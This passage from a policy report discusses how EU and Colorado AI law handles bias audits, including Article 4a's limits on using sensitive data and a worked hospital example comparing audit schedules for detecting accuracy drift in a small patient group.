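To measure accuracy by group, an organisation has to know which group each person belongs to. European data protection law restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European employer can compare women with men much more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

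The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use special categories to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. They may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and all of these conditions hold:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
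- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and strong security and privacy measures protect it.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

An organisation looking for drift should find the first condition fairly easy to meet, because synthetic data made at launch cannot show how people's circumstances have changed since. Deletion is more of a problem, because a hospital that corrects a gap and deletes its ethnicity records will have to collect them again to find out whether the gap has reopened. It could keep totals, such as 270 correct predictions out of 300 for one group, but it could not later calculate a measure it had not thought of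 at the time.

The provider has to monitor the system, but the hospital is more likely to know its patients' ethnicity. Read literally, Article 4a's ban on sharing would stop the hospital from sending those records to the provider. The hospital could instead calculate each group's accuracy itself and send only the totals, if the groups were large enough that the totals wouldn't identify anyone.

These restrictions protect people from organisations that could use the same records to discriminate. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies advised in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only where strictly necessary, with a clear scope and strong safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity test. It also states that the extended permission creates no obligation to look for bias, so an organisation newly covered by it can lawfully choose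 not to collect the data.

### Three clocks for an audit

A law can require audits at set intervals, after changes to the model, or after changes in what the model describes. Facchini favours the second option for models that a provider controls, and wants providers to announce changes and state the model version in every response. Liu favours the third, because changes in house prices can make fixed valuations more or less fair. Audits done only after a new model or a new valuation would miss this change in fairness.

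Suppose a hospital uses a frozen model to flag surgical patients who are likely to have complications, and learns each outcome within a month. The hospital treats 5,000 patients a month, 100 of them from a small group. At launch, ten of those 100 have complications. The model flags five of the ten, along with five patients who do not have complications, so it classifies 90 of the 100 correctly.

At the start of month two, the only clinic that gave this group aftercare closes. Ten more of every 100 patients in the group now have complications. The model's inputs have not changed, so it flags the same kinds of patients as before and misses all ten. Its accuracy falls to 80% for the group but drops only 0.2 points overall.

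| When the hospital runs an audit | When it finds the decline | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| once a year | end of month 12 | 110 |
| when the model changes | not while the model stays frozen | 10 more every month |
| when the group's outcomes change | probably by the end of month 4 | about 30 |

The yearly audit finds the decline only if it measures accuracy by group. An audit like New York's would miss it, because the model still flags ten of every 100 patients in the group. Audits on fixed dates are cheap and easy to plan for, but the delay in finding a decline depends on when it starts. If the clinic had closed just after an audit, the hospital would have taken almost a year to notice.

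More frequent audits can find problems sooner. Under a 2022 court settlement that Liu describes, Meta reported to an independent reviewer every four months. Audits on that schedule would probably have found the hospital's problem by the end of month four, but the hospital would have needed three times as many audits as with an annual schedule.

**A change in the model.** The model stays the same in this example, so a hospital that checks only when the model changes would do no checks and find nothing. This trigger is useful in the opposite case, where a provider replaces the model in month two and the patients' circumstances stay the same. A hospital that watched only complication rates would probably miss the replacement.

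Requiring a new audit after each update can become expensive when providers update often. A law can limit the expense by covering only material updates, as Colorado's notice rule does, but someone then has to judge which updates are material before testing them. A provider might also skip a small repair to avoid an audit.

Staff check for a change in the world each month by comparing the complication rate among the group's latest 200 patients with the 10% rate at launch. If they limit the total risk of a false alarm to 5% a year, they have about a 90% chance of detecting the rise once they have two months of outcomes from after the clinic closed. They can then compare those patients' outcomes with the model's predictions.

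This is the fastest of the three here, but it needs a monthly record of who belongs to the group, which may be sensitive data. If the hospital had to watch 50 groups of this size, it would need 300 patients from each for the same chance of detection, so the alarm would come about a month later. Some alarms would also reveal no problem with the model, because a model can handle a change correctly if its inputs already reflect it.

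A rule that requires an audit when a group's outcomes change would be the hardest timing rule to write into law. House prices are public, so a county can see when cheap homes gain value faster than expensive ones. For hospitals, a regulator would have to specify which outcomes to monitor, for which groups, and how large a change should trigger an audit. Monitoring only the model's inputs would be simpler, but it would have missed the clinic's closure.

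The three ways of timing checks fail in different situations, which is a good reason to combine them. Colorado's 2024 act combined the first two. Monitoring outcomes for a few groups as well would cover the situation that neither handles well.

### Objections from those who must comply

The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce's *2024 Legislative Session Recap* (2024) complained that Colorado's first act imposed heavy disclosure duties and gave businesses no chance to correct a violation. The 2026 law addresses the second complaint. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the business has 60 days to correct it before any enforcement. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations.

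European companies complain instead that they must prepare for requirements whose technical details are still missing. EU lawmakers acknowledged in the 2026 amendment that the burden has been heavier than expected, partly because the standards are late. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, but the rest were still in development. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment gave companies more time without fixing this.

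The burden of an audit is hardest to justify where a group is too small for the audit to detect a decline in performance. Colorado's first act exempted some employers with fewer than 50 staff from its impact assessments, but an organisation's size is a poor guide to whether an audit could detect a decline, because even a large hospital can have very few patients from a given group.

Much of the burden also comes from paperwork that would not reveal drift. Colorado's 2024 assessment had seven required parts, and none was a table of accuracy by group. Requiring less description of the system and adding this table, with the number of cases behind each figure, could reduce the burden and reveal more problems.
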